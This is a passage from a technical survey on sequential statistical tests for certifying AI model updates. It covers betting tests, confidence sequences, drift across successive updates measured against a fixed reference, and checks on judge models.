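### Changes that depend on the prompt

Richter and colleagues' test combines scores from all prompts, so it misses shifts that cancel out across prompts. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) bets separately on different kinds of input. For each new input, the method uses a kernel to estimate how the two systems' outputs differed on similar earlier inputs, then bets that the difference will recur. This suits *shadow deployment*, in which a company runs a new version on real requests but shows users only the old version's answers.

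In one simulation, the direction of the difference between the models depended on the input. Within 4,000 pairs of outputs, the betting test detected the difference in 77.4% of runs. A fixed-size kernel test, repeated with a threshold of 0.05/(j(j + 1)) for the jth test, detected it in at most 14.0%. For one set of yes-or-no outcomes, the rates were 96.0% for the betting test and at most 24.2% for the kernel test. In another simulation, the betting test detected 98.8% of permanent changes that began after observation 500, but only 53.6% of equally large temporary changes that ended at observation 2,000.

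Comparing each candidate output with 10 reference outputs instead of one improved the results substantially, but using 20 added little more. Using 10 is practical when the examiner has a local copy of the reference model. The experiments included simulated data, images of digits and weather sensor data, but no language models. For text, the results would also depend on how well an embedding model detects similar dilemmas.

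### Stopping with a verdict of equivalence

As with every difference or tolerance test, failing to reach a wealth of 20 does not show that the models are close. To show closeness, the examiner can compute a *confidence sequence*, an interval recalculated after each answer that has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at every point in the test. One way to build it is to bet against every possible gap at once and keep the gaps against which wealth is still below 20.

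An examiner can use a single confidence sequence to show either that an update is acceptable or that it made the model worse. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) approves an update when the interval for its increase in error lies entirely below the margin, and reports a regression when the interval lies entirely above zero. The same approach works for the gap between two refusal rates, except that the interval must lie entirely between the two margins to show equivalence. Because the interval is valid at all times, the examiner can stop as soon as it supports either conclusion.

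Balachandran also shows that some updates can be approved without labels. If two models give different answers to fewer than 2% of questions, their error rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. In replayed audits, this was enough to approve 56% of harmless updates. The shortcut works for fixed decisions but rarely for sampled answers, because even identical models often give different answers when sampled.

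Usama and Qadir use a confidence sequence to bound how often an update changes decisions on subjects it was not meant to affect. If no decisions change, they need 451 prompts to show that the rate is below 2%. A one-sided betting test designed for that margin needs 172, close to the 149 needed by a single test with a fixed sample size. If the true rate is 1%, the confidence sequence typically needs 2,340 prompts and the betting test 1,070.

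Most of the experiments compared the option each model rated most likely on multiple-choice questions. The method couldn't certify any update on open-ended chat, because serving noise pushed the disagreement rate far above any useful margin. Running the unchanged model with a different batch size altered the substance of 11% to 21% of its responses, according to a judge model. Comparing how often each version gives a certain kind of advice avoids this problem, because individual answers can change without changing the overall rate.

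### A fixed reference and a moving one

After each update, the examiner can compare the new version with the previous one or with the originally certified one. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and each update lowers the refusal rate by 1 point. Each version is within the margin of the previous one, but after ten updates the refusal rate has fallen by 10 points. An examiner who compared each version only with the previous one would miss this, even with perfect measurements. Balachandran, citing earlier work on medical algorithms, calls this gradual decline *bio-creep*.

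Adding the bounds from each update gives a valid limit on the total change, but the limit soon becomes useless. If each update may change up to 5% of decisions, the limit reaches 100% after 20 updates. Usama and Qadir measured the total directly by applying four updates in sequence to two models. They also trained "anchored" versions, with a penalty for departing from the previous model's answers on a sample of other prompts. The table shows the share of decisions outside the updates' intended subjects that differed from the original model's.

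| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change after four ordinary updates | 19.0% | 41.1% |
| Change after four anchored updates | 4.3% | 5.8% |
| Limit for anchored updates, adding up the steps | 12.0% | 17.6% |
| Limit for anchored updates, comparing with the original | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Comparing directly with the original gave a limit less than half the sum of the limits from the individual steps. A regulator's certificate refers to a particular version, so the main test should use that version as a fixed reference. Comparing each version with the previous one still helps identify which update caused a change. If an update deliberately changes the behaviour and the regulator approves it, the new version can become the reference, but that decision should be explicit.

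With a fixed reference, a single betting test can run through all the updates. Its null hypothesis is that every version so far matches the reference, and its overall false-alarm rate remains 5%. If the examiner wants a separate verdict on each update, they have to divide the 5% among the updates. Balachandran gives the k-th update a share proportional to 1/k², which keeps the total within 5% however many updates there are. To reject, the first test then has to reach a wealth of about 33 and the tenth about 3,290. If wealth grows 2% per prompt, the first test takes about 176 prompts and the tenth about 409.

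Once the provider withdraws the reference model, the examiner needs either its weights or its stored answers to test later versions against it. Usama and Qadir warn that later certificates are invalid if the developer uses test results on the stored prompts to choose or train the next version. They recommend fresh prompts when this can't be ruled out.

The scoring method has to stay fixed too. To check a judge model, Li runs a second betting process on the anchor set of human-labelled texts. If that process raises an alarm before the main one, or soon after it, the examiner blames the judge. With a window of 300 observations, this rule was correct in 110 of 120 runs where a stricter judging prompt had made the product seem worse.
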